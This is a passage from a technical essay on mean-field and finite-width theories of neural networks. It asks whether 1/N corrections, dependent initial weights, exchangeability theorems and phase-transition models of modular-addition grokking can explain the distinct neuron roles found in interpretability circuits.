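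Bordelon and Pehlevan found the same effect in 1,000 nonlinear networks of width 256, again trained on one example. The variance of the tangent kernel rose briefly and then fell below its starting value. With stronger feature learning, the variance of the training error peaked earlier and lower. The variance of the prediction on a new input stayed above zero at the end of training, but it was also lower in networks with larger γ₀. The independent-draw part of the variance increased with γ₀, so the neurons had not become more alike, but feedback between errors and kernels reduced the variance by more than this increase.

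In linear networks of depth four, however, kernel variance accumulated from layer to layer. Strong feature learning amplified this accumulation and could raise the temporary peak in the error's variance. But the kernels grew even faster, so their fluctuations shrank relative to their size.

In these examples, 1/N corrections matter less as a network learns more features. This counts against the idea that circuits come from those corrections, because we would then expect them to matter more.

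### Where the series breaks down

Finite-width effects grow with the amount of training data. In the linear network with D uncorrelated training inputs, each of the D errors fluctuates by about 1/√N, which adds a term of order D/N to the total squared error. The leading correction stops being accurate when D is comparable to N. If the network sees each example only once, the relevant ratio is d/N.

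In a more realistic test, Bordelon and Pehlevan trained convolutional networks of depth six on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They averaged the outputs of eight networks at each width. Averaging removes most of the variance between runs, and the remaining gap to a very wide network is the bias. Even after averaging, the narrow networks did worse and learned more slowly. The training loss of the averaged networks fell roughly as exp(−Rt), with a lower rate R at small widths. The reduction in R was proportional to 1/N for wide networks but departed from this at widths below about 100. When the team rescaled time by R, the loss curves for different widths coincided, and wider networks had less variance at the same stage of training.

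On a subset of 64 images, the 1/N correction to R was enough, which is consistent with larger datasets requiring higher-order terms. However, the team fitted R to the measured curves instead of computing it from the theory. The full calculation needs a matrix with about T⁴D⁴ entries for T time steps and D images, which is more than 10¹⁵ entries for 100 steps and 64 images.

### Central limit theorems

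Mathematicians have proved similar results for networks with one hidden layer. *Mean Field Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) proves a central limit theorem for training by stochastic gradient descent. In a network with N hidden neurons, the distribution of neurons deviates from the infinite-width distribution by a random amount of order 1/√N, and the theorem describes how this deviation evolves during training.

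Training makes the neurons dependent on one another, so the deviation might grow. In *A Dynamical Central Limit Theorem for Shallow Neural Networks*, Chen, Rotskoff and colleagues (2020) proved, under several sets of conditions, that the output of a trained network with N neurons ends up at least as close to the infinite-width limit as the output of N neurons drawn independently from the final infinite-width distribution. If the limit fits the training data exactly and training converges fast enough, the deviation on those data vanishes at the scale 1/√N.

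Trained neurons are therefore better coordinated than neurons drawn independently, but the coordination is simple. When the summed output is too high on some example, every neuron that affects that output receives the same error signal and adjusts. A circuit requires neurons to do different things for one another, which this mechanism does not produce.

One of Chen and colleagues' experiments comes closer. They trained networks of 128 to 2,048 neurons to imitate a two-neuron network, with 16-dimensional inputs and 20 runs per width. For about 1,000 steps the variance between runs was proportional to 1/N, and then it fell faster in the narrower networks. Over the same period, neurons that pointed in neither of the two target directions slowly lost their output weights, which Chen and colleagues attribute to finite width. This effect removes irrelevant neurons, which is needed to meet the requirement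 of few components, but a penalty on large output weights can produce a similar result. When the team added one, every neuron aligned with one of the two targets, and theorists expect that with such a penalty even the infinite-width distribution concentrates on a few kinds of neuron.

Pham and Nguyen (2021), in *Limiting fluctuation and trajectorial stability of multilayer neural networks*, extended the theory to any depth, where fluctuations in one layer affect those in the others. They proved that if training converges fast enough, it gradually eliminates the leading variance of the output. Descours, Guillin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty In Wide Two-Layer Neural Networks*, derived an explicit formula for the variance in networks with one hidden layer, including the noise from random batches of data. They compared it with 20,000 networks of 2,000 neurons, each trained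 to fit a cubic curve, and found good qualitative agreement.

### Agreement between networks of realistic width

Nobody can train an infinitely wide network, so Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, tested whether networks trained under µP stop changing as they get wider. On CIFAR-5m, an enlarged version of CIFAR-10, networks with as few as 128 channels per layer nearly matched the loss of much wider ones throughout a full pass over five million images. Reaching similar agreement took about 512 channels on ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, and widths of around 4,000 for transformers trained on the text dataset Wikitext-103.

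Besides having similar losses, wide networks of different widths gave similar predictions on individual test inputs, and their kernels and distributions of preactivations matched. The preactivation distributions matched even in the image networks, where they had become clearly non-Gaussian during training. The transformers' attention matrices also converged. This is the most relevant comparison for circuits, because an attention matrix records which positions in a text a head reads from. Vyas and colleagues take this agreement to suggest that infinite-width theory may also explain induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated pattern by looking up what followed it last time, though this still needs a direct test.

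More recent work supports this picture. *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (2025) reports negligible finite-width effects under µP in its tests, but clear ones under the lazy scaling. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025) draws the same contrast from earlier experiments, in which finite networks under the lazy scaling depart from their limit after a few steps. The agreement under µP is approximate. *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (2026) gives the error of a finite network as order 1/√N, and according to *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025), the best hyperparameters shift by order 1/N, so a value tuned on a small model is not exactly right for a large one.

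On the harder tasks, networks of different widths drifted apart as training continued. Vyas and colleagues fitted the final losses on ImageNet and Wikitext-103 with a constant plus a power of N. The perturbative theory predicts an exponent of −1 for every task, but the fitted exponents differed significantly from that. Bordelon and Pehlevan conclude in their journal version that finite-size effects late in training are not perturbative in 1/N. They found task-dependent exponents in a solvable lazy model by treating the kernel as a random matrix, without assuming that each entry stays close to its average.

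This leaves some room for finite width to have effects that the series misses, but the effects Vyas and colleagues measured were mostly harmful. An ensemble of narrow networks usually did worse than one wide network. As an exception, some ensembles of narrower networks beat ensembles of wider ones when trained repeatedly on images of which half had random labels. The networks were clearly overfitting in that setting, so the result provides little evidence about useful computation.

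### What a kernel can reveal about a circuit

In this theory, fluctuations are differences between training runs in quantities that are averaged over neurons. For the same pair of inputs, one run might give a kernel entry of 0.52 and another 0.49. Relabelling the neurons changes neither number, so the fluctuations carry no information about which neuron detects quotation marks.

The infinite-width part of the theory is more useful here. The distribution of single-neuron histories may have several clusters, each of which would be a distinct role. The rule for weight changes then produces connections that match these roles, because the weight from neuron j to neuron i grows when j is active on examples where a larger zᵢ would reduce the error. But each weight changes by only about 1/√N, and the next layer is affected by the sum of N such changes. So such a circuit would be spread across whole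 layers, unlike the 12-node circuit for closing strings.

Fluctuations can still give indirect evidence about roles. In a hypothetical layer A, each neuron responds to only one of two inputs, chosen at random, with strength √2. In layer B, every neuron responds to both inputs with strength 1 and independent random signs. Both layers have the same average kernel, with diagonal entries of 1 and off-diagonal entries of 0. In layer A, however, the number of neurons responding to each input varies between runs, and one more for the first input means one fewer for the second. The two diagonal entries therefore have a covariance of −1/N, if we ignore feedback from training. In layer B, the diagonal entries equal 1 in every run, and the off-diagonal entry fluctuates instead. The kernels from many runs would therefore be enough to distinguish the specialised layer from the shared one.

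This is a roundabout way to learn something that the activations of a single network would show directly. It also reveals nothing about how the neurons connect to the next layer.

Descours and Lacour (2026), in *Fluctuations of Nonlinear Observables in Mean Field Neural Network Training*, give a general test for such inferences. Under mild technical conditions, a set of measurements determines a quantity near a given distribution of neurons exactly when every small change to the distribution that alters the quantity also alters the measurements. In the example, the average kernel fails this test because mixing layers A and B in any proportion leaves it unchanged, while the share of neurons that respond to only one input can take any value from zero to one. Adding the fourth-order averages that govern the fluctuations would determine this share, but any finite list of averages leaves other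 properties of the distribution undetermined. The same problem occurs in trained classifiers, where theorists have proved that one kernel can fit quite different neuron codes.

A theory can predict a network's performance without describing its neurons' roles. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) reviews Bayesian theories that represent finite-width effects by rescaling the infinite-width kernel, in one case by a single number. These theories closely match experiments on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Both are fairly easy tests, because fully connected networks probably do not learn strong features on either dataset.

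## Networks whose initial weights are not independent

Expansions in 1/N start from independent weights and describe the dependence that finite width or training adds. Theorists can also make the initial weights dependent, and this dependence need not fade as the network gets wider.

### A shared random scale

Take a network with one hidden layer and an output factor of 1/√N, and multiply all its output weights by the same random number s:

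f(x) = (s/√N) · Σᵢ aᵢ φ(zᵢ(x)).

The aᵢ are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, and each new network gets a new s. For a given s, the central limit theorem still applies, so the output at infinite width is Gaussian with variance s²K, where K is the kernel entry for x with itself. But across networks, the output is a mixture of Gaussians with different variances. Its mean square is K·E[s²] and its mean fourth power is 3K²·E[s⁴].

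Statisticians measure the departure from a Gaussian shape by the excess kurtosis, which is the mean fourth power divided by the square of the mean square, minus 3. It is zero for a Gaussian. Here it equals

3 Var(s²) / (E[s²])².

If s² is 0.5 in half of the networks and 1.5 in the other half, the excess kurtosis is 0.75 at infinite width. The same formula applies to the earlier ReLU example, but there the variance S of a second-layer preactivation fluctuates only because the first layer is finite. The excess kurtosis in that example is 15/N, which is as large as 0.75 only if the first layer has 20 or fewer neurons.

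This dependence is strong, but it does not give any neuron a distinct role, because the neurons are i.i.d. given s. The value of s is fixed within any single network, so a researcher who examines that network will find independent neurons whose output weights are all somewhat large or all somewhat small.

### Interactions without finite width

Demirtas, Halverson and colleagues (2023) systematically study networks whose initial weights are not independent in *Neural Network Field Theories*. The central limit theorem requires many independent, identically distributed terms. If a network violates any of these conditions, its output can be non-Gaussian, which corresponds to an interaction in field theory. They introduce a parameter α that is zero when the neurons are independent, and calculate how the cumulants of the output depend on α and the width N.

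The cumulants in one of their examples correspond to a network whose output weights are independent but whose neurons, with probability α, all vary around one shared random number H. In suitable units the variance of the output is 1 + α, and its fourth cumulant is

9α − 3α² + (6 + 12α)/N.

The first two terms remain at infinite width. For α = 1 and N = 100 they contribute 6, and finite width adds only 0.18. The result agrees with the formula for a shared scale, because the shared H makes the output variance differ between networks.

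Dependence between weights does not always affect the network at infinite width. Demirtas and colleagues penalise networks in which the sum of all squared input weights is large. This couples every weight to every other, but it changes the fourth cumulant only by an amount of order α/N². The penalty has little effect because the average squared weight is already nearly the same in every wide network. A shared random scale still has an effect at infinite width because its variation does not average out.

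Interactions that come from finite width are also easier to approximate than those that come from dependence. For independent neurons, the cumulant of order r shrinks as N^(1−r/2), so one can stop after a few terms. When the interactions come only from dependence at infinite width, all the higher cumulants are proportional to α. Infinitely many cumulants then contribute to each coefficient in the action at the same order, so no finite number of terms gives a systematic approximation.

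Demirtas and colleagues also reverse the calculation and design a network for a given field theory. Their example is φ⁴ theory, the first interacting theory that physics students usually learn (φ stands for the field here, which is the network's output f). They start with an infinitely wide network of cosine neurons whose output is a free field. Then they multiply the joint probability density of all its weights by

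exp(−(λ/24) ∫ f(x)⁴ dx),

where λ is the strength of the interaction. This makes networks with large outputs less likely and couples the weights of all the neurons. They argue that an exact construction probably needs infinite width, because a finite network can only approximate some of the functions that the theory allows.

The formula suggests that such a strongly interacting network does not contain specialised neurons. The new factor depends on the weights only through the output, and each neuron contributes only about 1/√N to the output, so on a bounded region of inputs the factor hardly depends on any one neuron. The neurons in any small group therefore have almost the same distribution as before and remain almost independent of each other. The many weak correlations between pairs together still change the distribution of the output by an amount of order one.

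All of these networks are untrained. Demirtas and colleagues note that training generally makes weights dependent, but they leave the dynamics of learning to future work.

### Middle layers that collapse

Independent initial weights have a more drastic effect in deep networks that divide by N at every layer. In such a network, neuron k of a hidden layer has the preactivation

zₖ(x) = (1/N) · Σⱼ wⱼₖ φ(zⱼ(x)),

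where j runs over the neurons of the layer below. This differs from the deep networks of Bordelon and Pehlevan, which divide by √N between hidden layers and by N only at the output.

Araújo, Oliveira and Yukimura (2019), in *A Mean-Field Limit for Certain Deep Neural Networks*, studied networks of this kind with at least three hidden layers. They kept the weights nearest the input and the output random and untrained. They analyzed the network in terms of paths of weights, each running from the input to the output through one neuron per layer. They proved that the weights of a wide network stay close to "ideal particles", whose motion depends on the distribution of all the paths. The weights along a path need not be independent.

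Nguyen and Pham (2023), in *A rigorous framework for the mean field limit of multilayer neural networks*, give a more general theory and apply it to the middle layers, meaning every hidden layer except the first and the last. They assume that the network has at least three hidden layers and smooth, bounded activation functions such as tanh. They also assume that the initial weights within each layer are i.i.d. and that all the biases in a layer (the constants its neurons add to their weighted sums) start at the same value. Under these assumptions, after any fixed amount of training, all the neurons in a middle layer compute almost the same function of the input. For small learning steps, a neuron's preactivation typically differs from this common function by an amount of order 1/N^c, apart from logarithmic factors, for some c between 0 and 1/2.

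At the start, zₖ is an average of N terms with independent weights, so by the law of large numbers it is nearly the same for every k. The sensitivity of the output to a middle neuron is an average over that neuron's outgoing weights, so it too is nearly the same for every neuron in the layer. Gradient descent changes wⱼₖ in proportion to the activity of neuron j and the sensitivity to neuron k. All the neurons in a middle layer therefore receive the same changes and remain alike, which explains the collapse. Neurons in the first hidden layer avoid it because each has its own weights on the raw input, and those in the last hidden layer avoid it because each has its own weight to the output.

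Nguyen and Pham prove that, in a network with at least four hidden layers and no penalty on large weights, training adds the same deterministic amount to the random starting value of every weight between two middle layers, so the weights do not become equal. Two middle layers of 1,000 neurons each are connected by a million weights, which training moves as if they were a single parameter. In their preprint of the same work, Nguyen and Pham (2021) credit Araújo and colleagues with noticing this kind of degeneracy first.

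If the biases start at different random values, a middle neuron's function depends on its own initial bias. Middle neurons can then compute different functions, but two with the same initial bias still compute the same one.

The theorem fixes the training time and then lets N grow, so it does not rule out an escape that takes longer as N increases. The error bound in one of the propositions behind it grows exponentially in a power of the training time. Suppose that the initial differences between middle neurons, of size about 1/√N, doubled every unit of time. They would reach order one after about 7 units for N = 10,000 and about 10 for N = 1,000,000. Finite width could then separate the neurons into different roles, although Nguyen and Pham do not show that this happens.

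Practical networks usually divide by something closer to √N between hidden layers. The random part of each preactivation then remains of order one, so the neurons of a middle layer start out different. The collapse results from combining independent weights with division by N at every layer, and does not describe wide networks in general.

### Neurons with labels

Nguyen and Pham avoid the collapse by allowing the initial weights to depend on one another. They use a device called a neuronal embedding. For each layer they choose a fixed set of labels and a probability distribution over it. A network of width N draws one label for each neuron. Fixed functions then determine all the initial weights: the weight from neuron j to neuron k is

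wⱼₖ = w⁰(Cⱼ, C′ₖ),

where Cⱼ and C′ₖ are the labels of the two neurons. To build a wider network, one simply draws more labels. The labels do not change during training. The functions change instead, so at time t the weight is w(t, Cⱼ, C′ₖ), and in the infinite-width limit a system of differential equations determines how w evolves. Nguyen and Pham prove that a wide network follows this limit closely for any fixed training time.

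For example, suppose each neuron j has a label Cⱼ, set to +1 or −1 by a fair coin toss, and the weight between two neurons is the product of their labels. Any three of these weights are independent, so comparing two or three at a time doesn't reveal the pattern. But if two neurons in one layer connect to two neurons in the next, the product of the four weights is always +1. In the upper layer, neurons labelled +1 have the preactivation m(x) and those labelled −1 have −m(x), where m(x) is the average of Cⱼφ(zⱼ(x)) over the lower layer. If the labels in the lower layer also influence what its neurons respond to, m(x) is not zero, and the network has two distinct roles even at infinite width.

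Fully independent weights are harder to fit into this scheme, because they require a separate random number for each pair of neurons. Nguyen and Pham solve this by putting a random list of M weights into the label of each receiving neuron and a position in these lists into the label of each sending neuron. The positions must all be different, and M must be much larger than N to keep the labels nearly independent.

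Nguyen and Pham also use embeddings to prove that an infinitely wide network of any depth reaches the lowest possible loss if training converges in a suitable sense and the initial weights satisfy a condition they call bidirectional diversity. Each neuron in a middle layer has a pattern of incoming weights and a pattern of outgoing weights. The condition requires that, for every possible pair of such patterns, some neurons have patterns arbitrarily close to that pair.

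The main step is to show that diversity persists during training. One can follow the training equations backwards from any desired combination at time t to the initial combination that leads to it. The initial network contains neurons close to that initial combination, so the network at time t contains neurons close to the desired one. Therefore, for any function of the input, the last hidden layer contains neurons that approximately compute it. When the output weights stop changing, the error signal must be uncorrelated with what each of these neurons computes, which is possible only if no systematic error remains.

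This theorem is an impressive result about learning, but it is of little use for explaining circuits. Bidirectional diversity means that every possible role and every possible pairing of inputs with outputs is present before training starts and remains present at any finite time. The theorem guarantees that the whole population of neurons fits the data, but it doesn't identify which neurons contribute most to the fit. The initial condition is also artificial, because ordinary i.i.d. weights do not satisfy it in networks with two or more hidden layers.

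### What symmetry between neurons allows

Two theorems from probability show that labels are a very general way to make weights dependent. The theorems apply because the neurons in a layer are exchangeable, both before and after training. The usual initialisations treat all of these neurons alike, and so does gradient descent.

Bruno de Finetti's theorem, from the 1930s, concerns an infinite family of exchangeable random variables X₁, X₂, …. It states that such a family is always a mixture of i.i.d. families. One can imagine first choosing a distribution μ at random and then drawing every variable independently from μ. For any sets A₁, …, Aₖ,

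P(X₁ ∈ A₁, …, Xₖ ∈ Aₖ) = E[μ(A₁) ··· μ(Aₖ)].

For the network with a shared scale, μ is the Gaussian distribution with variance s². For a trained network with one hidden layer, Xᵢ contains all the incoming and outgoing weights of neuron i. At infinite width, exchangeable dependence then changes the usual mean-field picture only by allowing μ to differ between training runs. Within one run, the neurons are still independent draws from μ, so any distinct roles they have must correspond to different parts of that distribution.

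A counting argument shows why the theorem holds and how far off it can be at finite width. If we list the weights of N exchangeable neurons without recording which neuron is which, any k of the neurons are a random sample from the list without replacement. Sampling with replacement would make them independent given the list. The two procedures differ only if some neuron is drawn twice, which happens with probability at most k(k − 1)/(2N). For 10 neurons out of 10,000, this is less than half a percent.

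Like propagation of chaos, this approximation describes small groups of neurons but not rules that apply to a whole layer, such as having exactly one quotation-mark detector. Finite exchangeable networks can satisfy such a rule, which requires a kind of coordination between neurons that the infinite family excludes. A small random sample of neurons will rarely reveal this coordination.

De Finetti's theorem is not enough for the weights between two hidden layers. As Nguyen and Pham point out, relabelling acts on such a matrix in two ways, since one can permute the neurons of the lower layer and those of the upper layer separately. David Aldous and Douglas Hoover found the corresponding theorem independently around 1980. If an infinite matrix keeps the same joint distribution under all such permutations, one can write its entries as

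wⱼₖ = F(u, rⱼ, cₖ, eⱼₖ).

Here u is a random number shared by the whole matrix, rⱼ is a label for row j, cₖ is a label for column k, and eⱼₖ is noise specific to entry (j, k). All of these are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and F is a fixed function.

Independent Gaussian weights depend only on the noise e. Multiplying them all by a random scale adds a dependence on u, and the matrix of coin-toss products depends only on r and c. A basic neuronal embedding has the same form without u or e, and the lists of M weights put the noise back in.

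The formula also explains the collapse. When a neuron averages over a very wide layer, the row labels and the noise average out, so its preactivation can depend only on u and its own column label cₖ. Independent weights have no column labels, so every neuron in the upper layer computes the same function. Dividing by √N rather than N preserves the random sum of the noise, which in effect gives each neuron its own label.

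One can infer that, at infinite width, any dependence between weights that is unchanged by relabelling the neurons amounts to hidden labels for the neurons plus random numbers that they share. These labels are enough to express the roles neurons play in a circuit. A hidden neuron corresponds to a column in the matrix below and a row in the matrix above, so a single label can set both its incoming and its outgoing weights. One label could mark neurons that detect quotation marks and another those that classify them, and F could connect each kind to the right neurons in the next layer. Constructions of Boolean circuits in infinitely wide networks use labels of this kind, called "jobs".

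The theorems guarantee that some F exists for every exchangeable matrix, whether its weights are pure noise or implement an algorithm, so they do not predict which labels training will produce. They do not even determine the labels uniquely, because one can recode the labels and change F to compensate. To predict roles, a theory must derive F from the data and the training procedure. Nguyen and Pham's differential equations do this in principle, but their general results concern the loss and the collapse of the middle layers, and do not identify the roles that emerge for a given task.

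The infinite limit also restricts how small a circuit can be. In an infinite exchangeable family, infinitely many neurons have a given role if its probability is positive, and none do if its probability is zero. A circuit that uses the same 12 nodes at every width therefore cannot exist in the limit, so a theory of such circuits must either keep N finite or treat some neurons differently from the rest.

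## Modular addition as a phase transition between kinds of neuron

Modular addition is the task for which theorists have come closest to deriving the roles of neurons from the data and the training procedure. It works like adding hours on a clock, which starts again from zero at 12, so three hours after eleven o'clock is two o'clock. Researchers replace 12 with a prime number P, such as 113, and train a network to compute the sum c of two numbers a and b modulo P. Interpretability researchers have described the circuit that networks learn for this task, and physicists have worked out a mean-field theory of it, so we can compare the two.

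### The circuit in a trained transformer

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 hidden neurons on 30 percent of the 113 × 113 possible pairs. The network soon fitted these pairs perfectly, but it did badly on the others for about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data). Then its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100 percent, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

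The trained network turns numbers into angles. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle ωa, where ω = 2πk/P. The network uses trigonometric identities to compute the cosine and sine of ω(a + b), and gives each possible answer c the score

cos(ω(a + b − c)).

For each frequency, the score is 1 when c is correct, but some wrong answer scores 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores from five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The right answer then gets 5, and the answer that is one too high gets about −2.

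A neuron's role in this circuit is its frequency. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency explained more than 85 percent of the variation in activity. The outgoing weights matched these frequencies. For example, the 44 neurons with frequency 14 affected the output almost only through waves of that frequency. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the circuit's five frequencies from the output, the loss rose sharply. Removing everything except these five lowered the loss by 70 percent.

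They also used the circuit to follow training. The network memorised the training pairs during the first 1,400 epochs. The circuit then formed gradually until about epoch 9,400, while accuracy on new pairs remained low. Accuracy jumped only in the next phase, when weight decay, a penalty that shrinks all weights, removed the memorised solution. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, describes a similar, widely used explanation, in which a memorising circuit competes with a generalising one that is more efficient under weight decay. That explanation correctly predicted two new effects, including that a network that has learned to generalise can lose that ability.

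### Weights one can write down

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, found the same jump in a much simpler network and without weight decay. The network has one hidden layer, squares each preactivation and divides the output by N, as in the mean-field regime. Gromov also gave explicit weights that solve the task. A neuron with frequency ω has the weights

- cos(ωa + α) from the first number,
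- cos(ωb + β) from the second number,
- cos(ωc + α + β) to the answer c.

The phases α and β are random and differ between neurons. The preactivation is the sum of the first two cosines, and squaring it produces, among other terms, cos(ω(a + b) + α + β). Multiplying this by the output weight gives

½ cos(ω(a + b − c)) + ½ cos(ω(a + b + c) + 2α + 2β).

The first term is the score in the transformer's circuit. The second term and the remaining terms from the square contain random phases, so they cancel when averaged over many neurons.

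Gromov emphasises that these weights are not i.i.d., because the weights within each neuron are strongly correlated, but the neurons can still be independent of one another. *To grok or not to grok* (2023) writes the solution with phases drawn independently for each neuron, and the frequencies can be drawn the same way. With 1,000 such neurons, the output for the right answer exceeds that for any given wrong answer by about 0.5 on average, and this gap varies by only about 0.05 between draws. The computation only needs enough neurons of each type, so independent neurons can carry out modular addition almost without error.

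Trained networks do slightly better than networks with independently drawn random phases. Gromov found that gradient descent and the optimiser AdamW both reach weights close to the formula, with the output phase near α + β. The optimisers also adjust the phases of different neurons relative to each other, which makes the unwanted terms cancel more completely, so a trained network needs fewer neurons. This coordination improves a circuit that already works without it.

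### A loop between one neuron and the error

A formula for the weights shows that a mean-field distribution can represent the circuit. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) tried to derive such a distribution from the task in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*.

They consider networks trained by gradient descent with weight decay and added noise until the distribution of the weights stops changing. This final distribution is the Bayesian posterior for a Gaussian prior and noise of variance σ² in the training labels. Lowering σ² makes the network fit the data more closely, much as adding data would.

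In the mean-field regime the neurons are independent draws from a distribution with the action (negative log-probability)

S(w) = |w|²/(2σ_w²) − (σₐ²/2N) · (Σ t(x) φ(w·x))².

Here t(x) is the average remaining error on input x divided by σ², and the sum runs over the training set. The constants σ_w² and σₐ² set the sizes of the input and output weights in the prior. The first term makes large weights unlikely. The second makes a neuron more likely if its response overlaps with the remaining error. If the network has several outputs, the second term adds up their squared overlaps.

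The error in turn depends on the neurons. Averaging over the distribution of w gives the kernel K, and kernel regression gives the average prediction

f = σₐ²K (σₐ²K + σ²I)⁻¹ y.

Subtracting f from the correct answers y gives the error, which must equal the error in the action. Theorists call this an adaptive-kernel theory because the kernel adapts to the task until the two errors match.

Vaintrob and Greenspan illustrate the loop with an experiment on two-dimensional inputs. They trained a wide network, froze its output as a background, and then trained 2,048 neurons separately against that background. These neurons formed the same clover-leaf pattern of weights as the original ones and reached a similar loss when combined.

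### One frequency at a time

For modular addition, the loop involves a table of P² pairs and 2P input weights per neuron, but two symmetries reduce it to one unknown number.

Adding a constant to a, another to b and their sum to c leaves the task unchanged. It follows that the kernel's eigenvectors are waves, each with one frequency for a and one for b. Multiplying a, b and c by the same nonzero number, modulo P, also leaves the task unchanged. Because P is prime, this operation can turn any nonzero frequency into any other, so all waves with equal frequencies for a and b have the same eigenvalue λ. The correct answers consist entirely of such waves. Training therefore shrinks the error by the same factor everywhere, and the error that remains is r times the target, with

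r = σ²/(λ + σ²).

An untrained network has r = 1, and a perfect one has r = 0.

The action then splits into a separate part for each frequency. Let Φ be the squared strength of one frequency in a neuron's input weights. At the minima it is the same for both inputs, and there the action for that frequency is

S = P · (Φ − gΦ² + (γ/3)Φ³), with g = 2σₐ²P²r²/(Nσ⁴).

The first term comes from weight decay, the second from the overlap with the error, and the third from an extra penalty of strength γ that Rubin and colleagues add to keep the weights finite. Without this penalty, a neuron could grow large enough to change the error by itself, which would break the mean-field assumption that no single neuron matters.

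The action always has a minimum at Φ = 0, where the frequency is absent apart from small random fluctuations. If g² exceeds γ, a second minimum appears at

Φ = (g + √(g² − γ))/γ.

When g² reaches 4γ/3, the second minimum is as low as the first. Because P multiplies the whole action, even a small difference in height between the minima puts almost all the probability in the lower one. The typical value of Φ therefore jumps from zero to a distant minimum instead of growing continuously, which physicists call a first-order transition. Φ is the order parameter, the number used to tell which phase the system is in.

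### From one kind of neuron to two

Rubin and colleagues solved these equations numerically for P = 401 and N = 1,000 while lowering the noise σ². They predict three stages.

1. Above σ² ≈ 0.227, all weights fluctuate around zero and the network learns almost nothing about the sum.
2. Between about 0.227 and 0.175, both minima carry substantial probability, so the weights follow a mixture of Gaussians, one around each minimum. The remaining error r falls from 1 to about 0.7.
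3. Below about 0.175, almost all the probability is at the second minimum, and all neurons have specialised.

The middle stage exists because specialised neurons reduce the error that made specialisation likely. Rubin and colleagues compare this effect to compressing water vapour. The pressure rises until droplets form, which relieves the pressure and keeps the rest of the vapour from condensing all at once.

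One can reproduce these numbers by hand. With the published values σₐ² = 0.002/N and γ = 0.0001, the two minima tie when r/σ² is about 1/0.236. Before any specialisation r is 1, so the mixture begins at σ² ≈ 0.236. Because r/σ² equals 1/(λ + σ²), the minima stay tied only if λ + σ² stays at 0.236. As the neurons specialise, λ rises from zero to at most σₐ²Φ² = 0.06, so the mixture ends at σ² ≈ 0.176, where r is about 0.75. These estimates match the numerical solution almost exactly at the lower end and to within about four percent at the upper end.

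Earlier adaptive-kernel theories approximated the weights by a single Gaussian that stretches in directions useful for the task. A second minimum allows a distribution with separate clusters, which much better meets the requirement that neurons have distinct roles.

The theory also implies Gromov's rule for the phases, although the rule does not appear in the equations because Rubin and colleagues average over the output weights. Given a neuron's input weights, the mean of its output weight to the answer c is proportional to the overlap between the neuron's response and the error for c. For a neuron with cosine input weights, this overlap is proportional to cos(ωc + α + β), as in Gromov's formula.

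### Why a power series misses the second minimum

An expansion around a random network starts from the minimum at zero. A one-variable integral shows why such an expansion cannot find the other minimum, however many terms one calculates. Take

Z = ∫ exp(−M·V(x)) dx, with V(x) = x²(1 − x²)² + δx².

For small δ, V has a minimum of height zero at x = 0 and two more minima, of height about δ, near x = ±1. We can treat exp(−M·V(x)) as an unnormalised probability, where M is a large number corresponding to P in the theory, and calculate the average of x².

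Expanding around x = 0 gives 1/(2M(1 + δ)) plus terms in 1/M², 1/M³ and so on. For M = 100 and δ = 0.1, the first two terms add up to 0.0048, very close to the true average. At δ = −0.1, they rise only to 0.0060, but the true average is about 1.05 because the outer minima are now the lowest.

The outer minima contribute a term roughly proportional to exp(−Mδ). When δ is positive, this term vanishes faster than any power of 1/M as M grows, so every coefficient in its expansion in powers of 1/M is zero. The series therefore omits the outer minima before the transition, and afterward it still describes a minimum that no longer matters. Writing the series in powers of 1/N would not help, because Rubin and colleagues let N grow in proportion to P⁴, which makes any power of 1/N a power of 1/P as well.

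Finite width still affects when specialisation happens. The coefficient g contains a factor 1/N, so narrowing the network with everything else fixed can push it through the transition. The circuit therefore depends on width, but this dependence is not a small correction, and the circuit survives in an infinite-width limit if the other constants change along with N.

### What the trained networks tested

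The experiments in the paper concern a different task. The inputs are vectors of d independent Gaussian numbers, and the target depends only on z, the component of the input along one hidden direction:

y = z − 0.3(z³ − 3z).

Rubin and colleagues trained ensembles of 200 networks with an S-shaped activation function, starting from N = 700, d = 150 and D = 3,000 examples, then repeated the experiment with all three sizes scaled up and down together. The order parameter is the overlap between a neuron's weights and the hidden direction.

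At high noise the overlaps clustered around zero. At lower noise some neurons had overlaps near 1 or −1, and the networks began to learn the cubic part of the target. This change happened at a noise level of about 0.18 and was sharper in larger networks. The measured distribution of overlaps also approached the predicted one as the networks grew, though the agreement was worse near the transition. A kernel with fixed features would need about 500,000 examples to learn the cubic part. These results are good evidence for the theory's general mechanism.

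A second experiment used only 600 examples and a larger cubic part, and narrowed the network from 2,800 to 700 neurons. New peaks appeared in the distribution of overlaps. With 700 neurons, the loss on new inputs dropped sharply late in training, as in grokking.

The appendices derive the action for modular addition and explain how to solve its equations, but every trained network they describe learned the cubic target. The support for the modular addition theory is that it is consistent with Gromov's earlier experiments. Those experiments used ordinary gradient descent on part of the addition table, while the theory assumes noisy training at equilibrium.

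Vaintrob and Greenspan call the theory of the modular addition network "experimentally verified to extremely high precision". That description fits the cubic target better, and even there it applies mainly before the transition. They also write that the theory predicts the fraction of data at which grokking happens, but the modular addition calculation uses all P² pairs, so there is no such fraction to predict.

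### What the simplifications cost

They claim more broadly that the Fourier modes and the trigonometric mechanism follow from the theory. How far this is true depends on the simplifications that make the equations solvable.

Squaring the preactivation is probably harmless. Gromov's weights also work with ReLU, but they need a wider network. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026), which studies how gradient training produces this solution, used a squared activation as a control and found that second-order terms alone are enough for the network to generalise.

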